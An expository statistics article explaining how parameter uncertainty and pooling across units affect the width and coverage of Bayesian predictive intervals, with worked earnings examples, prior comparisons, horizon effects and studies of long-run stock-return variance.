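# Parameter uncertainty and pooling across units in Bayesian predictive intervals

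## What makes a forecast interval wide?

A predictive interval is a range that should contain a future outcome with a stated probability, often 90% or 95%. Central banks publish such ranges around their inflation forecasts, and a household deciding how much to save needs at least a rough one for its own income. The width of a Bayesian predictive interval comes from unpredictable future shocks and from uncertainty about the parameters of the process, such as its average level, which the forecaster has to estimate from a limited record. When the record covers many people, firms or countries, the forecaster can use data on the others to help estimate each one's parameters. This is called pooling, and it usually makes intervals narrower. How much narrower, and whether outcomes still fall inside as often as they should, depends on how the two sources of width combine.

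### One worker, five years of earnings

A worker earned $49,000, $57,000, $50,000, $55,000 and $49,000 over the last five years, an average of $52,000, and we want to forecast next year's earnings. We assume that the worker has a constant underlying level of earnings, μ, and that each year adds an independent, normally distributed shock (overtime, a lost bonus, an illness) with a known standard deviation of $4,000. In real earnings, good and bad years tend to persist, but this simple case includes both sources of interval width, which are uncertainty about μ and next year's shock.

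Even someone who knew μ exactly could not predict next year's shock. The spread that would remain if all parameters were known is *shock uncertainty*. In practice, nobody knows μ exactly. The five years average $52,000, but another five years from the same worker might have averaged $50,000 or $54,000. This extra uncertainty about μ is *parameter uncertainty*.

Before looking at this worker's record, a Bayesian forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible values of μ. These probabilities form the *prior distribution*. Using Bayes' theorem, the forecaster then multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the observed earnings given that value, and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the *posterior distribution*. If the prior is so spread out that it has almost no influence, the posterior for μ is normal, with mean $52,000 and standard deviation $4,000/√5,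 or about $1,800.

The forecast itself needs one more step. Let θ stand for all the unknown parameters (here only μ) and y_new for next year's earnings. The *posterior predictive distribution* is

p(y_new | data) = ∫ p(y_new | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

If μ is $50,000, next year's earnings follow a bell curve centred on $50,000; if μ is $54,000, the curve is centred on $54,000. The integral weights the curve for each possible μ by that μ's posterior probability, then adds the curves up. The combined curve is wider than any single one because the curves have different centres. θ can include much more than a mean. *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of model and any hidden states of the system as further unknowns to average over.

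According to course notes from Duke University, classical statisticians have mainly used a shortcut called the plug-in approach, in which they estimate θ and then forecast as if the estimate were the true value. A *plug-in interval* therefore accounts only for shock uncertainty.

### How the two parts add up

A short calculation separates the two parts of the variance. Write g(θ) for the mean of y_new when θ is known and v(θ) for its variance. For any fixed θ, the average of y_new² equals v(θ) + g(θ)². Averaging over the posterior gives

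E[y_new² | data] = E[v(θ) | data] + E[g(θ)² | data]

The predictive variance is this quantity minus the square of the overall mean, E[g(θ) | data]². Subtracting that square from the last term leaves exactly the variance of g(θ), so

Var(y_new | data) = E[v(θ) | data] + Var(g(θ) | data)

This identity is the law of total variance. The first term is the expected shock variance. The second is the variance of the conditional mean across the posterior, which measures how much the centre of the forecast varies between plausible values of θ.

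Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, use the identity to find out which ingredients of a model make its intervals long. Their simplest case is the worker's: a normal outcome with known shock variance σ², T observations, and a normal prior for the mean. If v₀ is the variance of that prior, then

Var(y_new | data) = σ² + σ²v₀ / (σ² + Tv₀)

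As the prior becomes vaguer, v₀ grows and the second term approaches σ²/T. More years of data shrink that term towards zero but don't change σ², so the predictive variance never falls below σ².

When the size of the shocks depends on the parameter, the true shock variance is unknown, so the first term uses its expected value, averaged over the posterior. Suppose we are forecasting a count, such as the worker's sick days in a year, and that counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean rate. For this model, Chaudhuri and colleagues derive an expected shock variance of (α + s)/(β + T) and a parameter variance of (α + s)/(β + T)², where s is the total count so far and α and β describe the prior. With α = β = 1 and nine sick days in five years, the two terms are 1.67 and 0.28.

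### Simulating the interval, and switching a part off

Few realistic models have formulas this tidy. Forecasters simulate instead, in four steps:

1. Draw a value of θ from its posterior. For the worker, this might be μ = $53,100.
2. Draw next year's shock, say −$2,600, and add it to get one possible outcome, $50,500.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many thousands of times, with a fresh θ each time.
4. Sort the outcomes. The 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90% interval.

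For the worker, the interval runs from about $44,800 to $59,200, a width of $14,400. *Sampling from the posterior predictive distribution*, a chapter in the manual for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, describes the same procedure. It uses the term "estimation uncertainty" for the uncertainty that enters at step 1 and "sampling uncertainty" for the uncertainty that enters at step 2.

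We can also use the recipe to measure how much parameter uncertainty widens the interval, by replacing the draw in step 1 with the posterior mean and keeping everything else the same. Every simulated outcome then starts from $52,000, and the interval runs from $45,400 to $58,600. Its width is $13,200, which is $1,200 less than before. The data, the model and the point forecast have not changed, so the $1,200 difference is due to parameter uncertainty.

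Moon, Schorfheide and Zhang (2023), in *Bayesian Estimation of Panel Models under Potentially Sparse Heterogeneity*, ran this comparison on real earnings data. They fitted a model to 20 years of records for 88 people in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American household survey. For each person, they compared the width of a 90% interval from the full posterior with the width of one that fixed all parameters at their posterior means. Parameter uncertainty added roughly a tenth to the width. They also computed a third interval from each person's own history alone, to see what the other people's records had contributed.

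Switching off parameter uncertainty needs some care in models with more unknowns. Chaudhuri and colleagues find that when the shock variance σ² is also unknown, uncertainty about it adds nothing to the predictive variance of their normal model, because the centre of the forecast does not depend on σ². That uncertainty still changes the shape of the predictive distribution, putting more probability near the centre and in the far tails. Fixing σ² at its posterior mean can therefore change the width of an interval without changing the variance.

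### Why widths do not add

The worker's plug-in interval is $13,200 wide. Leaving out the shocks instead, by skipping step 2, gives a 90% interval for μ alone, which is about $5,900 wide. The full interval is $14,400 wide, less than the $19,100 sum of these widths, because variances add and width is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The squares of the widths therefore add, so a source of uncertainty with a much narrower interval than the other adds little to the full width.

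If parameter uncertainty accounts for a share s of the predictive variance, removing it narrows a normal interval by the fraction 1 − √(1 − s). For the worker, the parameter term is one fifth of the shock term, or one sixth of the total, so the interval narrows by only about 9%. A share of one half would narrow it by 29%, and a share of three quarters would halve it. Pooling cannot narrow the interval by more than this fraction, because it adds information about the parameters but not about next year's shocks.

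### From one worker to a panel

A *panel* is a data set that follows many units, such as workers, firms, regions or products, over several periods. Panels often have many units and few periods. Liu (2016), in *Density Forecasts in Panel Data Models*, forecasts the performance of young firms. A firm's record cannot be longer than its age, however many other firms are in the data set.

A forecaster with panel data has to decide how much the data from each unit should inform the estimates for the others. *No pooling* estimates each unit's parameters from its own history alone, as in the worker's forecast above. *Complete pooling* gives all units the same parameters, so the whole panel helps to estimate a single μ for every worker, but the model leaves out any real differences between workers.

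*Partial pooling* lies between them. Each unit keeps its own mean, μ_i, but the forecaster assumes these means come from a common distribution, for example a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². The forecaster learns this distribution from the panel and uses it as the prior for each unit, which pulls every estimate towards the group. Statisticians call m and τ² *hyperparameters*. The *between-unit variance*, τ², measures how much the true means differ from unit to unit. Moon and colleagues illustrate partial pooling with an example from the economists Gary Chamberlain and Keisuke Hirano, in which a person brings an earnings history to a financial planner, who also has many other people's records and can use them to interpret that history.

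The common distribution is itself an estimate, so a fully Bayesian forecast must also account for uncertainty about it. Liu's forecast for a firm accounts for uncertainty about the future shock, about that firm's own parameters given the common distribution, and about the common distribution and any parameters that all firms share. The last two are both parameter uncertainty.

The worker now becomes a running example, with one change of scale. Dividing all amounts by $4,000 makes the shock variance equal to 1.

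| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of units in the panel | large |
| T | observations per unit | 5 |
| h | horizon, in periods ahead | 1 to begin with |
| μ_i | true mean of unit i | unknown |
| σ² | shock variance | 1 |
| m | population mean, the centre of the μ_i | unknown |
| τ² | between-unit variance | 0.2 |

On this scale, the worker's full 90% interval without pooling is 3.60 wide and the plug-in interval is 3.29 wide. A between-unit variance, τ², of 0.2 means that the workers' true levels have a standard deviation of about $1,800, so they are quite close together compared with the $4,000 swings from year to year. The sampling variance of a five-year average, σ²/T, also happens to be 0.2, but it measures how imprecisely five years of data estimate one worker's level rather than how much workers differ.

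### When narrow is good

Any forecaster can produce a narrow interval by ignoring a source of uncertainty, so intervals are judged by their *coverage*, which is how often they contain the outcome. *Average coverage* is the share of all units whose intervals contain their outcomes. *Unit-level coverage* is the probability, over repeated samples, that one particular unit's interval contains its outcome. The distinction matters for pooling because average coverage can be 90% when coverage is 93% for a typical worker and 70% for an unusual one. *Calibration* is agreement between an interval's stated probability and its actual coverage. In the running example, the 90% plug-in interval would contain next year's earnings only about 87% of the time, while the full interval, which is 0.31 units wider, reaches 90%.

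*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) puts calibration before sharpness, recommending that a forecaster look for the most concentrated distribution among those that are calibrated. Scores combine both qualities in one number. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the outcome. The *interval score* is the width of the interval plus a penalty for each miss. The penalty is 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, where α is 0.1 for a 90% interval.

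Correct average coverage and a small average width do not guarantee good intervals. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process in which the size of the next shock depends on the current value. One method took its 95% intervals from the true distribution of the next value; they covered 95.01% of outcomes with an average width of 4.00. A second method, built to minimise average width at the same coverage, covered 94.98% with an average width of 3.79, but had a worse interval score. It reduced the average width by shrinking its intervals to a single point when the shocks were largest, which is when a user would most want a wide interval.

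Calibration can also fail for reasons other than shocks and parameter uncertainty. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, notes that forecasters commonly compute intervals as if their best-fitting model were correct, and that these intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts of new data are often worse than the fit to old data suggests. The statistician Rob Hyndman, in R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), reports that nominal 95% intervals from a family of exponential smoothing models covered between 71% and 87% of later outcomes. He lists random error, parameter estimates, the choice of model, and the assumption that the process will continue as before as sources of uncertainty. Averaging over the posterior of θ accounts for parameter uncertainty, but a wrong model or a change in the process can still leave the interval too narrow.

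## How much wider does the interval get when the history is short?

So far we have treated the size of the worker's yearly shocks as known. In practice a forecaster has to estimate it from the same five years used to estimate the average, and with so few observations, uncertainty about the shock size widens the interval more than uncertainty about the mean does. For a single unit with T = 5 and no pooling, a correct 90% interval is about 42% wider than the plug-in interval.

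### If the forecaster knows the shock variance

Under a vague prior, the predictive variance is σ² + σ²/T, or σ²(1 + 1/T), as in the worker's first forecast. With ȳ for the average of the T observations, the 90% interval is

ȳ ± 1.645 σ √(1 + 1/T)

At T = 5 the square root is 1.095, so the unknown mean widens the interval by about 10%. Even with two observations, it would widen the interval by only 22%.

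### If the variance is unknown too

*Bayesian Forecasting* (Geweke and Whiteman, 2006) describes a forecast as ordinary Bayesian inference in which some of the unknowns are future values. On this view, σ is treated the same way as μ.

The standard vague prior for the pair is p(μ, σ) ∝ 1/σ, which is flat in μ and in the logarithm of σ. Let s² be the sample variance, the sum of squared deviations from ȳ divided by T − 1. The squared deviations from any other value μ add up to (T − 1)s² + T(μ − ȳ)², so multiplying the normal likelihood by the prior gives

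p(μ, σ | data) ∝ σ^−(T+1) exp{−[(T − 1)s² + T(μ − ȳ)²] / (2σ²)}

Integrating over μ removes the second term in the exponent and leaves one extra factor of σ:

p(σ | data) ∝ σ^−T exp{−(T − 1)s² / (2σ²)}

For any given σ, the outcome is normal around ȳ with variance σ²(1 + 1/T), as before. Averaging those normal curves over the posterior for σ gives

p(y_new | data) ∝ ∫ σ^−(T+1) exp{−A / (2σ²)} dσ ∝ A^(−T/2)

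where A = (T − 1)s² + (y_new − ȳ)²/(1 + 1/T). Now write t for the forecast error in units of its estimated standard deviation, t = (y_new − ȳ) / (s√(1 + 1/T)). Dividing A by the constant (T − 1)s² turns the density into

[1 + t²/(T − 1)]^(−T/2)

This is Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. The tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall. For the mean alone, *Objective Priors* (2011) gives a t distribution with the same degrees of freedom and scale s/√T. Adding next year's shock raises the scale to s√(1 + 1/T).

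Martin and colleagues point out that closed forms like this one mostly require an exponential-family likelihood, such as the normal or the Poisson, and a convenient prior.

The table gives half-widths of 90% intervals, in units of s when σ is unknown and in units of σ when it is known. If the forecaster knew both parameters, the half-width would be 1.645. The last column gives the actual coverage of the plug-in interval ȳ ± 1.645s.

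| T | Half-width, σ known | Half-width, σ unknown | Widening over 1.645, σ unknown | Coverage of 90% plug-in interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.01 | 7.73 | 370% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 3.37 | 105% | 71.0% |
| 5 | 1.80 | 2.34 | 42% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.92 | 17% | 84.9% |
| 20 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 8% | 87.5% |
| 50 | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3% | 89.0% |

At T = 5, the 95th percentile of the t distribution is 2.132, against 1.645 for the normal. The unknown variance therefore multiplies the width by 1.296 and the unknown mean multiplies it by 1.095, which together make the interval 1.42 times as wide as it would be if both were known. With fewer than five observations, almost all of the widening comes from the unknown variance.

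The worker's earnings deviate from their $52,000 average by −3, 5, −2, 3 and −3 thousand dollars, which makes s about $3,740. The 90% interval now runs from $43,300 to $60,700 and is $17,500 wide. A forecaster who knew that σ was $4,000 would have a narrower interval, $14,400 wide, even though s is slightly smaller than σ.

The figure of 42% compares two intervals computed from the same s. On average over many five-year histories, s is about 6% below σ, so the average correct interval is only about 33% wider than the interval with both parameters known. The width also varies between histories. With σ = 1 and T = 5, s falls between 0.42 and 1.54 in nine histories out of ten, which gives half-widths from about 1.0 to 3.6. A worker who happens to have had five calm years gets a narrow interval, and the heavy tails of the t distribution compensate for this possibility.

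The width of a plug-in interval also depends on which value of σ² is plugged in. The posterior for σ² is skewed, and at T = 5 its mean is 2s². Fixing μ at ȳ and σ² at this mean gives a half-width of 2.33, almost the same as the full interval's 2.34. Moon and colleagues measured parameter uncertainty in earnings forecasts by fixing every parameter at its posterior mean. When histories are very short, this method can hide most of the effect of an unknown variance. With three observations or fewer, the posterior mean of σ² is infinite, although the 90% interval is still finite.

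### How often plug-in intervals miss

A plug-in interval contains the outcome when the forecast error is smaller than 1.645s, that is, when t lies between −1.50 and 1.50. With four degrees of freedom this happens 79% of the time, so a 90% plug-in interval misses about twice as often as it should. Correcting only for the unknown mean, and keeping the normal percentile, raises coverage from 79% to 82%. Correcting only the percentile, by using the t distribution, raises it from 79% to 88%. If the plug-in interval uses the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance, which divides the squared deviations by T instead of T − 1, coverage is 75%.

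The relative error in the miss rate grows as the interval reaches further into the tails. At T = 5, a 50% plug-in interval covers 43% of outcomes, while a 99% interval covers 92% and so misses nearly eight times as often as it should.

The problem persists for rare events even with longer records. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, simulated many 50-year records and fitted distributions to them by maximum likelihood, as is usual in the extreme weather studies they discuss. Outcomes exceeded the estimated "200-year" level about once in 135 years for normal data, and once in 89 years for the generalised extreme value distribution, a three-parameter model for annual maxima. In the normal case, using the unbiased variance instead of the maximum likelihood one helped only slightly.

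The effect also occurs with distributions other than the normal. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) simulates the exponential distribution, which has one parameter. After ten observations, new values exceeded the plug-in threshold about 2.3% of the time instead of the intended 1%. The study covers 18 statistical models and finds that, for extreme value data, the gap grows when the parameters depend on predictors, because there are more coefficients to estimate.

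### Adding predictors

Suppose that the mean depends on a predictor x, such as the calendar year or the local unemployment rate. The forecaster fits a straight line with an intercept and a slope. If we measure x from its past average, x̄, the errors in the estimated height of the line at x̄ and in its slope are independent, with variances σ²/T and σ²/S, where S is the sum of the squared deviations of x from x̄. An error in the slope shifts the forecast by an amount proportional to the distance from x̄, so the predictive variance is

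σ² [1 + 1/T + (x_new − x̄)²/S]

When σ is unknown, the same argument as before gives a t distribution, now with T − 2 degrees of freedom. In general, a regression with k coefficients has T − k degrees of freedom. Its predictive variance is σ²[1 + x_new′(X′X)⁻¹x_new], where X is the table of past predictor values, with one row per period, and x_new is the row for the period being forecast. Averaged over the past rows, the added term is kσ²/T, but it can be much larger when the predictor values in x_new are unusual.

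A forecast from a time trend is always an unusual case in this sense, because the next year lies beyond every year in the record. With years 1 to 5, x̄ is 3 and S is 10, so a forecast for year 6 adds 9/10 of σ² to the 1/5 from the unknown mean. The 90% half-width is 3.41s, compared with 2.34s without a trend. If the predictor were at its past average, the half-width would be 2.58s, and the increase from 2.34s would come entirely from the lost degree of freedom. With 20 years of data, the half-width of the trend forecast is 1.91s.

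The worker's fitted trend is close to zero, a fall of $200 a year. Including it still widens the interval to $29,400, from $36,700 to $66,100. Leaving the trend out makes the interval $11,900 narrower, but this assumes that the slope is zero, which five observations are too few to establish.

### Why this Bayesian interval has exact coverage

A Bayesian forecaster conditions on the one history that occurred. According to Martin and colleagues, Geweke and Whiteman call this the principle of relevant conditioning. Coverage is defined over repeated samples, so a 90% posterior predictive interval need not have 90% coverage, though the interval here does for any true μ and σ.

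Over repeated samples, y_new − ȳ is normal with mean zero and variance σ²(1 + 1/T), because μ cancels in the subtraction. The sample standard deviation s is proportional to σ and independent of ȳ, so σ cancels when we divide by s to get the scaled error t. This error therefore has a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom for every μ and σ. Its posterior predictive distribution, derived above, is the same, so both calculations give the classical prediction interval found in statistics textbooks.

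Jewson and colleagues explain the general result behind this. Changing the origin and units of a normal variable, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, gives another normal variable, and some such change turns any normal distribution into any other. When exactly one transformation in a family takes each distribution in a model to each other one, the model has a matching prior, called the right Haar prior, whose predictive intervals have exact coverage. For the normal model, that prior is 1/σ. The exponential, log-normal and Weibull distributions also have this property, as do regressions built on them. The property does not hold for the gamma distribution or the full extreme value model, because no change of units alters their shape parameters.

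### The prior when T is tiny

Several priors that look equally uninformative give very different intervals when the history is short. Each row of the next table uses a flat prior for μ and a different prior for σ. Half-widths are again for 90% intervals with s = 1.

| Prior density for σ | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 20 | Actual coverage at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to σ (flat in σ²) | no interval | 4.52 | 1.88 | 99% |
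| Constant (flat in σ) | 10.31 | 2.98 | 1.83 | 95% |
| Proportional to 1/σ | 3.37 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 90% |
| Proportional to 1/σ² | 2.22 | 1.97 | 1.72 | 85% |

The choice of prior changes the interval's width by less than a tenth at T = 20, but at T = 5 the widest interval is more than twice as wide as the narrowest. With three observations, a prior that is flat in σ² gives no interval, because the posterior puts so much weight on very large values of σ that its integral is infinite.

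The 1/σ² row comes from Jeffreys' rule, a general method that derives a prior from how informative the data are about each parameter. Sweeting's *On predictive probability matching priors* (2008) shows that for a normal model with unknown mean and variance, 1/σ is the only prior whose predictive percentiles have the stated coverage at every probability level, apart from errors that shrink faster than 1/T. Under other smooth priors, the mismatch is generally of order 1/T.

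Many models have no prior that works at every coverage level. In *The predictive discrepancy*, Sweeting and Jewson (2026) look for priors that keep the overall mismatch as small as possible, if necessary by letting the prior depend on the data. One of their examples is a normal distribution whose mean and variance are the same unknown number, θ. With T = 50 observations, a large-sample approximation bounds the error in one-sided coverage at about half a percentage point for the best prior. The bound is 8.5 points for a prior proportional to θ², which statisticians have used to get accurate intervals for θ itself. A prior that works well for estimating a parameter can therefore be a poor one for forecasting. Both bounds are inversely proportional to the number of observations, so at T = 5 they would be ten times as large, and the approximation would be doubtful.

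An informative prior can narrow the interval substantially. Suppose the forecaster has prior knowledge of σ equivalent to ten observations. At T = 5 and s = 1, the half-width falls from 2.34 to 1.93 if the prior guess for σ equals s, and to 1.31 if the guess is half of s. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the guess is accurate. In a panel, the shocks of other units can supply this prior knowledge, which is one way pooling narrows intervals.

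A wrong prior for the mean similarly reduces coverage. In the worker's case with σ known to be $4,000, suppose the forecaster's prior for μ has a standard deviation of $2,000. The 90% interval covers 91% of outcomes if the true level equals the centre of the prior, 88% if it is $4,000 away, and 79% if it is $8,000 away. Coverage averages exactly 90% over true levels drawn from the prior. The same average holds for any proper prior that describes how the true values are actually distributed, but it does not guarantee 90% coverage for a particular worker.

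### Dynamic models, and other reasons why intervals are too narrow

Exact coverage also fails when past outcomes help to predict the next one. In the simplest such model, the first-order autoregression, this year's outcome equals α times last year's plus a shock. The forecaster estimates α by regressing each outcome on the one before it, and those earlier outcomes also depend on α and on past shocks. Rescaling the outcomes does not change α, so the distribution of the forecast error still depends on α after dividing by s, and coverage varies with the true α.

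Some textbooks recommend the t distribution for such models anyway. Chatfield objects that general theory does not support this correction, and adds that it makes little difference except in series shorter than about 20 observations. The independent-data table is consistent with the second point, since the t percentile at T = 20 is only 5% larger than the normal one. Chatfield says the effect of parameter uncertainty on coverage is of order 1/T and warns that it can matter below about 50 observations, especially in models with many parameters and at longer horizons.

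*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) reports a simulation that fits this account. The simulation generated artificial series from a dynamic model, fitted the model to 90 observations and forecast the next ten. When the fitting procedure was given the correct form of the model, the 80% and 95% intervals contained the actual values only slightly less often than they should have.

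The correct form of model for a real series is unknown, and Chatfield considers this a more serious source of error than uncertainty about the parameters. In *Calculating Interval Forecasts*, Chatfield (1993) illustrated this with two models that fitted the same data plausibly. One assumed that the series returns to a stable level, and the other, which allowed it to drift, gave much wider intervals. In a later chapter, he judges the wider intervals more realistic because the series rose sharply near its end, and notes that the difference between the two models was far larger than parameter uncertainty would produce.

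The same chapter describes the statistician David Draper's assessment of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. None of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future within a chosen model was only about 20% of the total predictive variance. Chatfield concludes that forecasters can usually substitute estimates for the true parameters and ignore the correction. That advice suits a single series of 50 or more observations, where the plug-in interval in the independent-data table covers 89%. With five observations per unit, the plug-in interval loses 11 percentage points of coverage even when the model is exactly right, and any error in the model adds to that loss.

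## Does parameter uncertainty matter more further ahead?

The intervals so far have mostly been for the next period. Whether parameter uncertainty matters more at longer horizons depends on the process. If a series drifts, an error in the estimated drift recurs in every period of the forecast and eventually outweighs the shocks. If a series keeps returning to a fixed level, the variance from the shocks and the variance from parameter uncertainty both stop growing. The most difficult series return slowly, at a speed the forecaster does not know.

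### A series that drifts

In a *random walk with drift*, each value equals the previous one plus a constant μ, the drift, and a shock with variance σ². Economists often describe the logarithm of a stock price this way. Suppose that we know σ and have observed T changes. The value h periods ahead is the latest value plus hμ plus h new shocks. The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to hσ². With a vague prior, the posterior variance of μ is σ²/T, and multiplying μ by h multiplies that variance by h². The predictive variance is therefore

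Var(y_{T+h} | data) = hσ² + h²σ²/T = hσ²(1 + h/T)

An error in the estimated drift pushes the forecast in the same direction every period, while positive and negative shocks partly cancel. With T periods of data, parameter uncertainty therefore makes up h/(T + h) of the forecast variance at horizon h, which reaches one half when h = T. The table assumes T = 20 and compares the full interval with one that treats the estimated drift as exact.

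| Horizon h | Widening from the unknown drift | Parameter share of variance | Coverage of 90% plug-in interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% | 89% |
| 5 | 12% | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 41% | 50% | 76% |
| 50 | 87% | 71% | 62% |

An unknown σ widens the interval by the same percentage at every horizon, about 5% with T = 20, because the t distribution from the previous section applies whether h is 1 or 50.

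Only a longer record improves the estimate of the drift; more frequent measurements do not. The estimate is the average of the T changes, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by T, so the values in between have no effect on it. Monthly data do give a better estimate of σ than annual data.

### A series that returns to its mean

In the running example, a worker's earnings vary independently around a constant level. If that level does stay constant, the 90% interval for earnings 20 years from now has the same width as the one for next year, 3.60 on the example's scale.

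Most series return to their mean more gradually. Take the first-order autoregression from the previous section, now with a mean μ and with ρ for its coefficient. Each period, the series keeps a fraction ρ of its distance from μ and receives a new shock, so the forecast h periods ahead is μ + ρ^h(y_T − μ). If we know ρ and σ and estimate μ from T observed steps, with a vague prior, the two parts of the predictive variance are

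shock variance = σ²(1 − ρ^(2h)) / (1 − ρ²)

parameter variance = σ²(1 − ρ^h)² / [T(1 − ρ)²]

As h increases, the forecast goes from depending mostly on the latest value to depending mostly on μ, so the parameter variance grows and then levels off once ρ^h is close to zero. In the limit, it equals the shock variance multiplied by (1 + ρ)/[T(1 − ρ)]. The next table shows how much the unknown mean widens the interval when T = 20.

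| ρ | h = 1 | h = 5 | h = 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 12% | 39% | 72% |
| 1 (random walk with drift) | 2.5% | 12% | 41% | none |

A series with ρ = 0.95 returns to its mean, but its intervals widen almost as much as a random walk's over the first 20 periods.

These figures are for the value in one future period. For a total over h periods, parameter uncertainty matters more further ahead even when the series has no persistence, because an error in the estimated mean enters the total h times. The worker's total earnings over the next h years have a predictive variance of hσ²(1 + h/T), the same formula as for the random walk. With T = 5 and h = 20, parameter uncertainty is 80% of the variance. The 90% interval for the worker's average earnings over those 20 years is about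 $6,600 wide, compared with $2,900 for the plug-in interval. Data on other workers can therefore improve this forecast much more than a forecast of next year's earnings.

### When the persistence is unknown

So far we have assumed that ρ is known. Suppose instead that the posterior gives ρ = 0.9 a probability of one half, and 0.8 and 1.0 a quarter each. The series has a known mean of 0, shocks with variance 1, and a latest value of 4. For the next period, the forecast could be centred on 3.2, 3.6 or 4.0, and uncertainty about ρ widens the interval by only about 4%. Ten periods ahead, the possible centres are much further apart.

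| ρ | Posterior probability | Centre at h = 10 | Shock variance at h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1/4 | 0.43 | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 1/2 | 1.39 | 4.62 |
| 1.0 | 1/4 | 4.00 | 10.00 |

The expected shock variance is 5.50 and the variance of the centres is 1.76, for a total of 7.26. If we fix ρ at 0.9, the total is 4.62. Uncertainty about ρ raises both terms because the size of the accumulated shocks also depends on ρ.

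The interval also becomes lopsided. With ρ fixed at 0.9, it runs from −2.14 to 4.93. The full 90% interval runs from −2.07 to 6.80, so all the widening is at the upper end. Raising ρ from 0.9 to 1.0 moves the centre up by 2.6, whereas lowering it to 0.8 moves the centre down by only 1.0. The high value of ρ also comes with the largest shock variance, which makes the tails heavier than those of a normal distribution. If the latest value were −4, the long tail would point downwards. If it were 0, the distribution would be symmetric but still have heavy tails.

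A posterior for ρ that extends above 1 has more drastic effects, because the series can then grow explosively. Suppose the mean is known and the forecaster estimates ρ and σ from 20 observed steps, with a prior that is flat in ρ and proportional to 1/σ. The posterior for ρ is a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. The variance of a ten-period forecast depends on the average of ρ²⁰, which is infinite under that distribution. The ends of the interval remain finite, but the variance no longer describes its width. Forecasters can avoid this by ruling out values of 1 or more, but the prior just below 1 then strongly influences long-range forecasts.

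### Two centuries of stock returns

Whether stocks become safer for investors who hold them longer depends on many of these effects. A return over several years is the sum of yearly log returns. If yearly returns are independent and the investor knows their mean, the variance per year is the same at every horizon. If the mean is unknown, the variance per year rises with the horizon, by the factor 1 + h/T. *Mean reversion*, a tendency for better years to follow bad ones, can make it fall.

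Barberis (2000), in *Investing for the Long Run when Returns Are Predictable*, measured these effects by computing how much an investor should put into stocks. The data were 523 months of New York Stock Exchange returns in excess of Treasury bills, from June 1952 to December 1995. For each horizon up to ten years, Barberis drew a million possible returns from the posterior predictive distribution and found the share of stocks that maximised expected utility for a buy-and-hold investor. Barberis also repeated the calculation with the parameters fixed at their posterior means.

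With independent returns and fixed parameters, the best share to hold in stocks was the same at every horizon. Parameter uncertainty lowered it by about 10 percentage points at ten years for an investor with a risk-aversion coefficient of 5. The reduction was about 35 points when the investor used only the last ten years of data. The formula above helps explain the difference. For a 120-month horizon, an unknown mean raises the variance by 23% with 523 months of data and doubles it with 120.

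Barberis then let the dividend yield (dividends divided by price) predict returns. An unexpected rise in prices lowers the dividend yield, which lowers the forecast of later returns, so gains and losses partly reverse. With fixed parameters, this reversal cut the standard deviation of the ten-year return from 45.2% to 23.7%. The estimate of the dividend yield's effect was imprecise, with a posterior mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.21. At the ten-year horizon, an investor with a risk aversion of 10 who ignored this uncertainty would have put over 30 percentage points too much of the portfolio in stocks. With parameter uncertainty included, stocks were generally still more attractive at long horizons than at short ones, but by much less than with fixed parameters.

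In *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?* (2009, final version 2012), Pástor and Stambaugh reached the opposite conclusion about long horizons. They used 206 annual inflation-adjusted American stock returns from 1802 to 2007. In their model, the expected return is a hidden series that follows a first-order autoregression. The dividend yield and two interest-rate variables give only imperfect information about it, whereas Barberis had assumed that the dividend yield captures it completely. The predictive variance per year was about 45% higher at a 30-year horizon than at one year, and about 80% higher at 50 years. The factor 1 + h/T would increase it by only 24% at 50 years. They split the variance into five components.

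| Component of variance per year | Contribution at 30 years |
|---|---|
| Unexpected returns | Same as at one year |
| Mean reversion | Negative, and larger in size than the total variance |
| Uncertainty about future expected returns | Positive, nearly offsets mean reversion |
| Uncertainty about the current expected return | Almost a quarter of the total |
| Parameter uncertainty about the centre of the forecast | About two thirds of the unexpected-returns component |

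Parameter uncertainty also affects the first four components, because each is an average over the posterior. Pástor and Stambaugh estimated a 76% probability that the true variance per year is lower at 30 years than at one year. The predictive variance per year was still higher at 30 years, because less likely parameter values imply very large variances and because the centre of the forecast is uncertain. For an investor with a 30-year horizon and no savings from wages, accounting for parameter uncertainty lowered the best initial allocation to stocks from about 85% to 57%.

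The increase in variance depended on the model. Under different priors, the 25-year variance per year was 1.15 to 1.42 times the one-year figure. In quarterly data from 1952 on, the 50-year variance per quarter was 1.3 to 1.4 times the short-run figure with imperfect predictors, but only 0.6 times with perfect ones.

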